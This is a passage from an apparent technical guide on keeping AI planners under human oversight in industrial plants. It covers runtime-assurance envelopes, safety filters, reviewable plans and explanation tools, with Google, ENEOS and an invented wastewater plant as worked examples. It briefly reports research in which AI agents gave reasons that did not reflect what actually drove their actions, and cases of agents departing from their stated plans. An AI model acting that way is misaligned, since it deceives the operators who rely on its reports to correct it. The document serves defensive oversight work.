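The Simplex architecture combines a complex controller, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a decision module that chooses between them. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented it as a way to upgrade working plants safely. In one of the paper's anecdotes, researchers had demonstrated better set points on a pilot plant, but the line manager kept them out of the factory because the last attempt to change the control code had stopped production. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes how engineers have more recently put the same arrangement around deep learning and reinforcement learning.

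At the invented plant, the planner is the complex controller and fallback control is the simple one. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) gives a rule for choosing between them. The decision module predicts what would happen if the complex controller ran for one more interval and the simple one then took over permanently. If the plant could reach a forbidden state before or after that handover, the simple controller takes over immediately.

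Suppose the permit limit for ammonia is 5 mg/L. Ammonia can rise by at most 0.5 mg/L in one 15-minute interval under the planner. After the fallback takes over, it can rise by another 1.0 mg/L before the extra oxygen brings it down.

- At 3.4 mg/L, the highest possible peak is 3.4 + 0.5 + 1.0 = 4.9, so the planner may continue.
- At 3.6 mg/L, the peak could be 5.1. The fallback takes over at once and keeps the peak to 3.6 + 1.0 = 4.6.

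The switch therefore happens at 3.5 mg/L, well below the permit limit, because an alarm at 5 mg/L would come too late. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the need for such a gap with a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall, which hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time.

If the plant starts in a recoverable state, the rule keeps it in one, because the module allows each interval only after confirming that a handover at its end would still work. This holds only if the assumed rises are the true worst case and the module and fallback work correctly. Sha and colleagues also assumed that the plant's state is observable. If the ammonia analyser reads 1 mg/L too low, the planner can continue until the true value is 4.5 mg/L, and the peak could then reach 6.0 mg/L.

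The fallback itself may be inadequate. For example, a fixed oxygen set point of 2 mg/L could fail to control ammonia in cold weather or when diffusers are clogged. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that checks made while a system is running can replace advance proof that its backup controller is safe. The plant would still need a safe state to aim for, because it can't simply stop.

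### A predictive safety filter

Simplex replaces the planner completely when a plan fails its test, whereas a predictive safety filter changes the plan only as much as necessary. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes a version of the filter that takes a proposed action and searches for the nearest permitted action from which a safe sequence can follow.

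Let p be the planner's proposed action, u₀ the action that the filter will apply, and u₁, u₂ and so on the later actions in its backup plan. Let x be the state of the plant and f the model that predicts the next state. The filter looks n steps ahead and solves this problem:

Minimise |u₀ − p|, subject to:

- x₀ is the plant's current state.
- xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ) for each step i from 0 to n − 1.
- Every state and every action is within its limits.
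- Every combination of state and action is one for which the model is reliable.
- xₙ is in a set of states that a known controller can keep safe from then on.

If p already satisfies the conditions, u₀ equals p. When there are several actions at once, p and u₀ are sets of values, and the filter minimises the distance between them.

This example uses a deliberately crude model of the invented plant. Ammonia is at 2.5 mg/L and must stay at or below 5 mg/L. Each 0.1 mg/L of oxygen below 2.0 raises ammonia by 0.2 mg/L over an hour, and each 0.1 above 2.0 lowers it by the same amount. The morning load will add 3.1 mg/L of ammonia in the second hour. The oxygen set point can range from 1.5 to 2.5 mg/L, and the backup plan must end with ammonia at or below 4.0 mg/L. The planner proposes an oxygen set point of 1.6 for the first hour, and the backup plan uses the maximum of 2.5 after that.

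| Oxygen set point in first hour | Ammonia after 1 hour | After 2 hours | After 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 mg/L (planner's proposal) | 3.3 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| 1.8 mg/L (filter's choice) | 2.9 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

A simple range check would pass the proposed 1.6, because both it and the ammonia level an hour later are within the hard limits. But by the second hour, even maximum aeration couldn't prevent a breach. The filter therefore applies 1.8, the smallest change that keeps it possible to prevent a breach.

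A result of exactly 5.0 leaves no room for error, so the fuller version of the method uses tighter limits further ahead, where predictions are less certain. If the limit for the second hour were 4.8, the filter would have to choose 1.9. When the filter can't find a new safe plan, it follows the rest of the last one it found.

Wabersich and Zeilinger illustrated the method on a simulated pendulum, which is very different from a sewage works. In *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), they warn that even minor departures from the model's assumptions can make such a filter fail, and they propose a way to recover. Clogged diffusers would be one such departure.

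A filter disturbs the process less than a full switch, but it is harder for the operator to follow. With Simplex, either the planner or the fallback controls the process, whereas a filter may leave her with a set point of 1.8 that came from neither her nor the planner. Hobbs and colleagues report that people put more trust in an automatic response that is easy to understand and matches their training, which favours Simplex where the fallback is good enough.

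### Google's data centres

Google moved from AI recommendations to direct AI control of its data-centre cooling between 2016 and 2018. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the earlier stage. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained neural networks on records from thousands of sensors to predict how efficiently a data centre would use energy. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the system could check its recommendations against operating limits.

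The team tested the system on a live data centre, turning the recommendations on and off. Evans and Gao report that it consistently cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. Cooling is only part of a data centre's overhead, so this cut total overhead by 15%.

By August 2018, the software was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, attribute the change to the operators, who wanted similar savings without the manual work. The operators had learned useful practices from the software's recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. The new system produced a set of actions every five minutes, so vetting every action would have meant reviewing 288 sets a day.

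The operators' request shows that vetting was laborious, but vetting may still have been useful. Gamble and Gao don't report how many recommendations the operators rejected, or how many of those would have caused trouble.

The system had eight safety mechanisms. The table gives a possible equivalent of each at the invented plant.

| Mechanism at Google | Possible equivalent at the invented plant |
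|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring for breaches of safety limits | A separate program compares ammonia, oxygen and tank level with their limits |
| Automatic switch to a neutral state after a breach | The oxygen set point returns to 2 mg/L |
| Smooth transfer during a switch | The set point moves in small steps |
| Two checks on every action | The planner checks the plan, and the site's control system checks it again against its own list |
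| Constant communication between the cloud and the site | Fallback control takes over if no plan arrives for 30 minutes |
| Estimates of uncertainty | The planner discards actions whose effects it can't predict well |
| Conventional rules as a backup | Oxygen stays fixed and the iron dose follows the flow |
| Human override at any time | The operator can switch the planner off |

Only the override depends on someone noticing a problem while the planner is running. The operators also defined the limits that the software used in its own check. Much of their work had moved from judging individual actions to setting these limits.

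Google also kept the system within a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some savings for safety and reliability. Gamble and Gao expected to widen the range later. They report that the improvement over past performance grew from 12% at launch to around 30% after nine months, and they attribute the growth to additional data. But the comparison was with the period before AI control, so changes in weather or equipment could also have contributed. The 30% isn't directly comparable with the 40% from 2016, which came from switching the recommendations on and off.

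### After the data centres

DeepMind and Google next worked with Trane Technologies, a building-controls company, on the cooling plants of a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. Luo and colleagues tested this system more carefully, alternating daily between the AI and Trane's conventional controller for three months at each site. They discarded the first two hours after every handover and compared only hours with similar weather and demand. The AI used about 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the commercial building. Trane had tuned its controller beforehand, so the savings compared with an average plant might be larger.

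The project needed 59 limits on actions and 24 on measurements, and setting them was difficult. Building managers could easily tell whether a situation was unacceptable, but they struggled to list every such situation in advance. Sometimes the limits conflicted and left the planner with no permitted action. At other times the limits forbade the AI to take a step that the conventional controller took, and the team had to relax them. The team also found sensors that used different units from the limits. A limit with that fault may never trigger, or may trigger all the time, so staff need to test the limits as carefully as the planner.

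*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence from these trials as two live field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. The survey doesn't count Google's data centres as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning, although Luo and colleagues describe their core algorithm as similar to the one used there. Whether the data centres count as reinforcement learning matters less for oversight than the missing operating record. Gamble and Gao's announcement doesn't report how often the safety mechanisms intervened or what happened when they did.

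### The distillation column at ENEOS Materials

ENEOS Materials provides a longer record. At its Yokkaichi plant in Japan, a distillation column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level stable while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. The company chose this task because its conventional controllers had not managed it.

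The automation company Yokogawa supplied the planner, and the project began in August 2020. The team first trained the planner on a simulator of the plant. Engineers then reviewed its behaviour and sent the planner back for more training if they found the behaviour difficult to explain or the energy benefit was unclear. The review used past and live data, according to a joint announcement by Yokogawa and JSR, the plant's owner at the time (Yokogawa, 2022). It covered what the planner did when problems occurred and whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions.

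For the next six months, operators reviewed the planner's recommendations and entered the ones they accepted by hand. The planner then controlled the valves directly, within rule-based limits and with the plant's alarms and interlocks still active. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference that the AI model "was never the only safety barrier".

The first autonomous run lasted 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. According to Control Global, it produced no off-spec product and required no manual takeover. However, in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the production team recalls that operators phoned several times during the run to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. They could have switched it off, but evidently didn't feel free to do so without asking. The lack of takeovers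 therefore doesn't mean that operators saw no reason to take over.

The operators later became comfortable with the planner, and its unfamiliar moves may well have been good. Google's software also surprised operators by making colder water than usual in winter to save energy. An unfamiliar action is worth investigating, but it is poor evidence of a mistake.

After a maintenance shutdown, the trial continued for most of a year, through outdoor temperature changes of about 40°C. Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials jointly reported that the planner reduced steam use and related carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control (Yokogawa, 2023). ENEOS Materials formally adopted the planner in March 2023, and by the 2026 report it had been running for more than four years.

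These results are all company claims. Control Global labels its report "Produced with support from Yokogawa", and the other accounts come from Yokogawa or jointly from the two companies. The 40% applies only to steam used to maintain the column's liquid level. None of the accounts reports how many recommendations operators rejected during the six-month review, or how often the limits blocked an action. They do show that a chemical company was willing to keep such a planner in routine use, which most trials cannot show.

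### Moving up a stage, and moving back

Both companies started with recommendations and kept conventional control available after letting the software act directly. The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners likewise urges more caution once software acts directly. The earlier stages are still needed with an envelope in place, since Hobbs and colleagues intend such protection to supplement confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

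The invented plant could use four stages:

| Stage | What the planner does | What the plant needs before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulation | Makes plans for simulated days and recorded ones, including storms and sensor faults | Engineers can explain its unusual choices, and it handles the bad days acceptably |
| 2. Advice | Recommends values that operators enter by hand | Staff have seen it in storms and cold weather, and have investigated the recommendations that operators rejected |
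| 3. Narrow closed loop | Moves the oxygen set point between 1.8 and 2.2 mg/L | Every shift has practised switching to fallback, and engineers have explained each intervention by the envelope |
| 4. Wider closed loop | Moves the oxygen set point between 1.5 and 2.5 mg/L | No further stage; staff review the limits every year |

Time alone is a poor criterion for moving to the next stage. Suppose the planner would mishandle an event that occurs at random, once a year on average. A 35-day trial would have about a 91% chance of missing that event, and a six-month trial about a 61% chance. The plant therefore needs a list of conditions the planner must be tested under, and it can use the simulator for those too rare or dangerous to wait for. Moving to closed loop also requires a time budget with some minutes to spare.

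The planner should move back a stage when the evidence that justified its promotion no longer applies. An unexplained breach of a limit is one reason, and a change to the plant can be another, even if it is an improvement. Luo and colleagues saw readings jump when technicians recalibrated sensors, and cleaning a chiller's heat exchanger immediately improves the chiller's efficiency. If the invented plant replaces its clogged diffusers, the planner should return to the narrow range until staff have compared its predictions with new measurements.

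A new version of the planner raises the same issue. The companies' accounts of Yokkaichi are hard to reconcile. The 2023 announcement says the same model stayed in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown, while Yokogawa's case study describes a new version that started after the 2022 maintenance shutdown. Luo and colleagues retrained their planner every day, too often to give each version a six-month review. Instead, they tested new models against a few dozen relationships that experts knew to be true, such as that running too many chillers at low demand uses extra energy. Staff at the invented plant could check that every new version predicts more ammonia when oxygen falls. The envelope would not need fresh approval each time, because its checks don't depend on how the planner works.

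Returning the planner to an earlier stage should be easier than advancing it to the next one. Advancing it can wait until the operators, the engineers and the environmental scientist have met, but the operator on shift needs the authority to move it back at any hour without asking permission.

### Harm inside the limits

An envelope protects only against dangers that someone has turned into a limit. The planner could hold the oxygen at 2.5 mg/L all night when 1.8 would do, wasting electricity without crossing any limit. Actions that are harmless on their own can also cause harm in combination. For example, an oxygen set point of 1.5 mg/L might be fine on a dry night but too low while the storm tank is emptying into the treatment process.

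Optimisation makes this worse because it tends to push a plant towards its limits. If less air always costs less, the cheapest permitted plan will often use the lowest permitted set point. Staff who accepted 1.5 mg/L for an occasional quiet night may find it has become the normal setting. They should either set each limit at a value they would accept every night or restrict how many hours the planner can keep the plant near it.

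A limit can't respond to something that no instrument measures, such as nitrous oxide escaping from the invented plant's tanks.

Slow harm is hard to handle even when the plant can measure the action that causes it. Luo and colleagues, for example, did not let their planner decide the order in which chillers switched on and off, because that order could change only every few weeks and its effects were too slow for a planner that mostly looked minutes ahead.

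For the iron dose, the wastewater plant could instead rely on the monthly limit on total cuts. Suppose the fallback would use 200 kg of iron salt a day, and the planner cuts this by 10%, or 20 kg, on every dry weekend day. If the envelope limits total cuts to 60 kg a month, it will permit three of these cuts and block the fourth.

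## Checking a plan before it is carried out

At the invented wastewater plant, the operating envelope blocks the most dangerous plans, and a person must approve about six of the remaining plans each day. An operator can find some errors in fifteen minutes, but only if the plan gives her something to check. With a message that reads "Empty storm tank, 14:00 to 20:00", she has to rely on her memory and her trust in the planner.

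### What a reviewable plan contains

A plan that a person can check needs six parts:

- Actions and times: which pump or set point changes, to what value, from when until when.
- Predicted states, such as tank level and ammonia, each with a range. Without a range, nobody can tell afterwards whether a miss was ordinary variation or a fault.
- Binding limits, which are the limits that changed the plan. They show where it has no slack.
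- Assumptions about the weather, the sensors and the equipment.
- The best alternative that the planner rejected, and the reason.
- How to undo the plan, and the time after which undoing it no longer helps.

Software developers who supervise AI coding agents have similar habits. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that they put much of their effort into the plan so that they would have less to supervise later. They drafted it with the agent to uncover assumptions and missing details before any code ran. They also wrote down non-goals, which are things the agent should leave alone. At the treatment plant, "the iron dose does not change" would be a useful non-goal, because any change to the dose would then stand out as a mistake.

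The right amount of detail in a plan is hard to judge. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, and the developers didn't always know in advance how much to tell an agent. When plans left too much open, agents misread the goal or overlooked constraints. A control-room plan can also be too detailed. An operator can read six short entries in 15 minutes, but not several hundred predicted values.

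### A review before a storm

At 13:00, the invented plant's 3,000 m³ storm tank still contains 1,800 m³ from earlier rain. Sewage is arriving at 400 m³ an hour, and the treatment process can handle 700. Heavy rain is forecast to raise the inflow to 1,100 m³ an hour from 21:00 until 03:00. The planner proposes emptying the tank before the rain arrives, which requires the operator's approval.

| Part of the plan | Entry |
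|---|---|
| Actions and times | Pump stored sewage back into treatment at 300 m³/h from 14:00 to 20:00, with the oxygen set point at 2.4 mg/L |
| Predicted states | Tank empty at 20:00, then holding 2,400 m³ at 03:00 (range 2,000–2,800); ammonia peaks at 2.6 mg/L while the tank empties (range 2.2–3.0) |
| Binding limit | Treatment flow of 700 m³/h |
| Assumptions | The noon rain forecast and the tank's level sensor are right; both return pumps work, at 150 m³/h each |
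| Rejected alternative | Start at 16:00, when electricity is cheaper; the expected storm would then fill the tank completely |
| Undoing it | Stop the pumps at any time; no emptying is possible after 21:00, when the storm takes up all the treatment capacity |

The operator first checks the arithmetic. Six hours at 300 m³ an hour is 1,800 m³, which empties the tank. The returned sewage and the normal inflow add up to 700 m³ an hour, exactly the treatment limit. During the storm, the tank will have to take 1,100 − 700 = 400 m³ an hour, or 2,400 m³ over six hours. That leaves 600 m³ to spare, or 200 m³ at the top of the range.

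Then she reads the assumptions and finds the error. One of the two return pumps has been in the workshop since Monday, and nobody has entered this in the planner. A single pump would remove only 6 × 150 = 900 m³ by 20:00. The tank would then have room for 2,100 m³, so the expected storm would send 300 m³ of untreated sewage into the river, and a storm at the top of the range would send 700 m³.

Rejecting the plan and doing nothing would be worse, because the tank has room for only 1,200 m³ and would overflow by another 1,200 m³. The site has a portable pump that can move 125 m³ an hour, and the crew can have it running by 15:00. She enters the real pump capacities and asks for a new plan. In the new plan, the working pump runs alone for an hour and removes 150 m³. Both pumps then run from 15:00 to 21:00 and remove 6 × 275 = 1,650 m³, so the tank is empty just as the storm arrives. This plan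 no longer has a spare hour, so she tells the crew to phone her if the portable pump isn't running at 15:00.

She also has to check the rest of the new plan. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they had to review an agent's code again after every correction, because the agent might have made unnecessary changes elsewhere. The planner could shorten this check by marking each entry that differs from the rejected plan.

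### Why checking can be easier than finding

The operator checked the storm plan with a few multiplications, while the planner may have compared thousands of schedules to produce it. Classical planning, a long-established branch of AI, makes this difference in effort precise. It describes the world as a list of facts that are each true or false, such as "valve 3 is open". Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which change some of the facts. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting facts to a goal.

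To validate a plan, a program checks that the first action's preconditions hold, applies the action's effects and moves on to the next action. After the last action, it checks that the goal has been met. *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning* proves that checking a sequence of steps this way takes polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem and the plan.

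Finding out whether any plan exists is much harder in the worst case than checking a given plan. Bylander proved in 1994 that this problem is PSPACE-complete for STRIPS, a standard notation for classical planning. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) explains that a computer can solve a PSPACE-complete problem using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and that every other problem solvable within this limit can be converted into it. Nobody knows a fast method that works for all such problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

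Suppose a plant has 20 valves, and a plan consists of 12 valve movements. A validator checks only those 12 steps, whereas a search that tried every sequence of 12 movements would have to consider 20¹², or about four million billion, sequences. Real planners use much more efficient searches. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) points out that many planning systems are practical despite the worst-case result. Bylander attributed their practicality to methods tailored to a particular domain.

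A plan is easy to check only if it spells out its steps. *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* (2014) examines plans stored in a compressed form. If every solvable problem had a plan that was both short to describe and easy to verify, a widely held belief about computational complexity would be false. In a control room, the instruction "run the usual storm routine" is short but hard to check, because the operator first has to work out which pumps will run and when.

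A successful check also doesn't show that the plan is the best one. Deciding whether a plan of at most a given length exists is PSPACE-complete too. The operator can confirm that the storm plan prevents an overflow, but she can't confirm that no shorter plan would also prevent it.

In a treatment process, where flows and concentrations vary continuously, the validator would run a simulation instead of checking a list of facts. It would still need only one run for each plan. But the validator checks a plan only against the model. It would have approved the first storm plan, because the model contained two working pumps and the sewage fits if both run.

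Bainbridge thought a person could not check each plan in real time, so a program that can is useful. It can check all 96 plans a day before they are carried out, which leaves the operator more time for the pumps and the forecast.

### Rerunning the plan on another simulator

An optimiser tends to favour plans that exploit its model's mistakes. If the model overestimates how well bacteria remove ammonia at low oxygen, plans with low oxygen will look cheap and the planner will choose them. Checking the plan against the same model repeats the mistake, but a different simulator may expose it.

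Monsia, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution*, used two simulators to develop controllers for a drinking-water network. The controllers set the chlorine dose at five points every five minutes, using readings from 17 chlorine sensors and two flow meters. EPANET, a simulator widely used for water networks, was too slow for testing candidate controllers. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to imitate it and evolved controllers by testing them on the imitation, with 350 candidates in each of 100 generations. They ran the best controllers on EPANET and used the results to improve the imitation. Finally, they tested the controllers on a three-day EPANET scenario that they had kept out of training.

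A short test of the imitation can be misleading. One version was trained only on single-step predictions, while another was also trained on longer sequences. Their mean squared errors were almost the same for predictions five minutes ahead, at 0.935 and 0.949. Over 250 minutes, the first version's error score was 253.7 and the second's was 42.9. Operators who compared only the next reading with the prediction would have no reason to prefer the second version, even though the storm plan depends on predictions 14 hours ahead.

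The final test gave these scores, where lower is better:

| Controller | Chlorine outside its limits | Chlorine used | Infection risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant dose, 10 mg/L | 0.105 | 43,200 | 5.160 |
| Constant dose, 250 mg/L | 0.840 | 1,080,000 | 3.612 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 0.114 | 3,637 | 5.160 |
| Evolved, with objectives added in stages | 0.463 | 484,300 | 3.627 |

The reinforcement-learning controller did very well on the first two measures but poorly on infection risk, because it had learned to add almost no chlorine. The evolved controller nearly matched the infection score of the 250 mg/L dose with less than half the chlorine. Monsia and colleagues had left infection risk out of the optimisation because contamination occurs at random, and calculated it only in the final evaluation. A rerun is therefore more informative if it also measures something the planner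 was not trying to improve.

After retraining, the imitation's predictions became much smoother than EPANET's results. Monsia and colleagues consider this helpful because it encourages steady dosing. A reviewer should be more wary, since a model that smooths out short peaks may miss those that exceed a limit. EPANET also supplied the imitation's training data, so an error in EPANET's chemistry could affect both models. The final test covered a single scenario on one simulated network, so it is weak evidence of how the controller would perform in a real one.

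The second simulator at the invented plant should be built by different people from those who built the planner's model, and should use different data where possible. Suppose the planner's model predicts an ammonia peak of 2.6 mg/L while the storm tank empties, but an older model from the plant's designers predicts 3.9 mg/L. The difference gives the operator a reason to test how strong the stored sewage is, although it doesn't show which model is right. But if both simulators take their equipment list from a database that wrongly shows two working pumps, both will make the same mistake.

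The developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* likewise used disagreements between agents to find weak assumptions. One developer described to Dhanorkar and colleagues giving two agents the same prompt and being more confident when their answers were similar. However, agents with similar training can make the same mistake.

### Why this plan and not another

An operator who questions a plan often has a particular alternative in mind. She might ask "Why start pumping at 14:00 and not 16:00?", which has fewer possible answers than "Why start pumping at 14:00?" The answer might be that starting at 16:00 would leave 600 m³ in the tank and no spare room during the expected storm. This is called a contrastive explanation, and the software produces it by running both options through a model and comparing the results.

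Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, built a system that answers such questions about a controller trained by reinforcement learning. They tested it on a standard control problem in which two pumps feed four connected water tanks. The user types a question, and language models choose an analysis tool, run it and explain the result. The system can compare the controller's behaviour with three kinds of alternative:

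- A different action, held for a chosen period.
- A different manner, such as "more conservative".
- A different controller, such as one that only switches the pumps on and off. A language model writes the code for it.

For a more cautious version of a plan, the system calculates:

new value = previous new value + α × (planned value − previous new value)

With α between 0 and 1, the action changes more gradually. If the invented plant's planner would drop the oxygen set point from 2.0 to 1.2 mg/L at once, setting α to 0.5 lowers it to 1.6, 1.4 and then 1.3 mg/L over the first three steps. The operator can then compare the model's predicted energy use and ammonia for each version.

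Kim and colleagues report that the system matched questions to the right analysis 96.7% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how often an operator who reads the answers would reject a bad plan. The comparison also depends on the simulation behind it. On the day of the storm, an answer to "Why not 16:00?" would have assumed two pumps, just as the original plan did.

### Which inputs drove the decision

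Feature attribution estimates how much each input contributed to a decision. SHAP, a common method, divides the difference between a planner's actual decision and its average decision among the inputs. Each input's share is the average change in the decision when that input is added, calculated over every possible order of adding the inputs. If the average oxygen set point is 2.0 mg/L and the planner chooses 1.4, low ammonia might account for −0.5 of the difference, low flow for −0.2 and cold water for +0.1, for a total of −0.6 mg/L.

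In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) applied SHAP and two other tests to a controller for industrial air compressors. They report energy savings of about 4% compared with the installed controller. System pressure and the demand forecast dominated the new controller's decisions, which makes physical sense. If it had responded mostly to an irrelevant input, that would have been a reason for concern.

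SHAP can't show whether a decision is right. If the ammonia analyser has drifted and reads too low, SHAP will still rank "low ammonia" as the main reason for cutting the oxygen. Inputs that change together are another problem. Rain, for example, raises the flow and dilutes the ammonia, so a method that varies the two separately may test the controller on conditions that never occur at the plant. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a variant called Causal SHAP that accounts for these dependencies.

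Another test that Bezold and colleagues used may suit reviewers better. They built artificial situations, some more extreme than anything in the training data, and checked whether the controller responded sensibly, for example as forecast demand rose at different pressures. An engineer can write down the expected response before seeing the result. At the invented plant, staff could raise the ammonia reading from 2 to 4 mg/L and change nothing else. If the planner then lowers the oxygen, they have found a fault.

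### Policies that people can read

The plant could instead replace the neural network with rules that people can read. A decision tree might set the oxygen to 2.4 mg/L when the storm tank is emptying, 2.2 when ammonia is above 2 mg/L, and 1.7 otherwise. An operator who reads those rules may notice that none of them covers cold water, which slows the bacteria.

Operators need to know whether the readable version runs the plant or only describes the network that does. If a tree only describes the network and agrees with it on 98% of plans, then at 96 plans a day the two would disagree about twice a day, perhaps mostly in storms. If the tree runs the plant, the plant does what the operator reads. Bezold and colleagues caution that readable substitutes may only work well in conditions that were common in the training data, so staff should test them in rare ones.

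Making a controller readable may reduce its performance, but there are few measurements of how much. The survey of explainable reinforcement learning covers two studies that compared SHAP with linear model trees, which sort situations into branches and apply a simple formula in each. In both, the trees produced explanations faster, but that doesn't show how well a tree would control a process. To find out, a plant would have to run the network and its readable replacement through the same simulated year, including storms and cold weather, and compare the results.

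Google chose readable code for a scheduling problem in its data centres and reports no loss in performance. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system uses language models to propose programs, tests them automatically and builds on the best ones. Google used an early version to improve how its Borg software assigns computing jobs to machines. A poor assignment can use up a machine's memory while leaving much of its processing capacity idle, or the reverse.

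The *AlphaEvolve* white paper prints the resulting rule, which is short enough to work through by hand. Let c be the processing power that a job needs, divided by the amount free on a machine, and let m be the same ratio for memory:

Score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Borg favours the machine with the highest score, although other objectives also affect its choice. If a job would use half of a machine's free processing power and half of its free memory, the score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. If it would use 20% of the free processing power and 80% of the free memory, the score is −(0.2 + 0.8 + 4 + 0.25) = −5.25. The rule therefore favours machines on which the job would use similar proportions of the free processing power and memory.

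Google tested the rule in a simulator on recent workloads that had not been used to develop it. After introducing the rule across all its data centres, Google measured an average recovery of 0.7% of its computing resources. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announcement, the rule had been in production for more than a year.

According to the white paper, AlphaEvolve was chosen over deep reinforcement learning because its code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. The paper gives no performance figure for reinforcement learning, so the size of the advantage is unknown. The rule's task is also easier than a wastewater planner's. The rule uses two ratios and ranks only machines that Borg has already found able to run the job. A bad ranking could waste capacity but would not put a job on a machine that can't run it.

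Readable code can still be misunderstood. The published code calls c and m "residuals", which usually means what is left over, but they are the shares the job would use. Someone who relied on the names alone would read the rule backwards. A readable design can also surprise experts. Google DeepMind (2026) later reported that AlphaEvolve had proposed a "counterintuitive" circuit that engineers built into the company's next AI chips.

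### Do explanations help people reject bad advice?

An explanation can help an operator find a mistake, or it can make a bad plan more convincing. The experiments that Dhanorkar and colleagues review had mixed results. Shang and colleagues found that people made better decisions when shown how a different situation would have changed the AI's answer. Another team found that people over-relied on AI less often when its wording expressed uncertainty. But Schuff and colleagues warned that people misread explanations because of their own biases and the explanations' superficial features, and other studies link information from AI systems with more over-reliance.

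*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which people took fluent writing or citations as a sign that an answer was accurate. It also describes anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before making their own.

None of this research measures how well process operators review plans. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe most experimental work on oversight as narrow, with artificial checking tasks and indirect measures of success. The results are a reason to test explanations before relying on them, but they can't predict what would happen in a particular control room.

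Such a test has to count decisions on good and bad plans separately. Suppose an operator reviews 100 plans, of which 10 are bad. Without explanations, she accepts 80 of the good plans and rejects six of the bad ones, so she makes 86 correct decisions. With explanations, she accepts 89 good plans but rejects only three bad ones. She now makes 92 correct decisions but lets through seven bad plans instead of four.

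An explanation seems more likely to help if the operator can compare it with something she already knows. For example, she can check "Both return pumps work" against the maintenance log, but "This schedule balances storm readiness with energy efficiency" sounds reasonable however many pumps are working. Mitchell and colleagues recommend building pauses into a review to make people think. At the invented plant, the operator could be required to enter the available pumps before the plan appears. She would form her own view first, and the planner would have had the right number from the start.

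### When people check the plan in place of the work

Reviewing a plan is useful only if the software then follows it. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers relied heavily on an agent's stated plan as a faithful account of its work. They judged the code's quality partly by how good the plan looked, and checked the plan because reading all the code took much more effort. One participant said, "I just look at the plan", and did not care what the agent did in between. The developers also rarely watched agents at work, so they could easily miss a departure from the plan.

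The interviews show that this habit exists among experienced users, but not how common it is or how many errors it lets through. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the same company as the researchers, and they mostly gave agents small tasks. The paper by Mitchell and colleagues is not independent support, because it cites the same finding and shares an author, Samir Passi, with the interview study. But it also cites research in which agents gave reasons that didn't reflect what had driven their actions, which is a further reason for concern.

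Unlike a coding agent's plan, the hypothetical planner's plan is a schedule of values that it sends to the controllers. A language model could summarise the schedule wrongly, but the schedule itself is what the planner is set to do at that moment. However, after the operator approves a plan, the planner will issue 28 replacements between 14:00 and 21:00, so by evening the pumps could be following a schedule she has never seen.

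Her approval therefore has to limit later plans. A separate program could compare each new plan with the approved one and require her approval again if a pumping rate changes by more than 10% or the finishing time moves by more than 15 minutes. Until she responds, the pumps would keep to the approved schedule, within the operating envelope. For example, a new plan at 17:00 might stop the portable pump for an hour to save electricity, which would leave 125 m³ of sewage in the tank when the storm arrives. The program would require her approval before the pump stopped.

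## Showing operators what the plant and the planner are doing

Most plans at the hypothetical wastewater plant take effect without the operator's approval, so she can catch a mistake in one only by noticing it on the screen while the plan is running.

Conventional control screens show levels, flows, oxygen readings and which pumps are on. That is usually enough when a set point stays where somebody left it. Once a planner can move the set point every 15 minutes, a reading that matches its set point shows only that the controller is working. If oxygen drops to 1.5 mg/L, the operator needs to know whether the planner lowered the set point or the blowers can't keep up.

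### Five things on one screen

During closed-loop operation, the screen has to show the physical state of the plant, the planner's present goal, its next action, its distance from each limit and its confidence. At 02:00 on a dry night, it might show this:

| What the operator needs to know | Entry on the screen |
|---|---|
| Physical state | Oxygen 1.7 mg/L; ammonia 2.6 mg/L, rising by 0.1 every 15 minutes; blowers at 62% of full output |
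| Present goal | Save electricity until the morning load arrives |
| Next action | Oxygen set point to 1.6 mg/L at 02:15, then up towards 2.2 from 05:00 |
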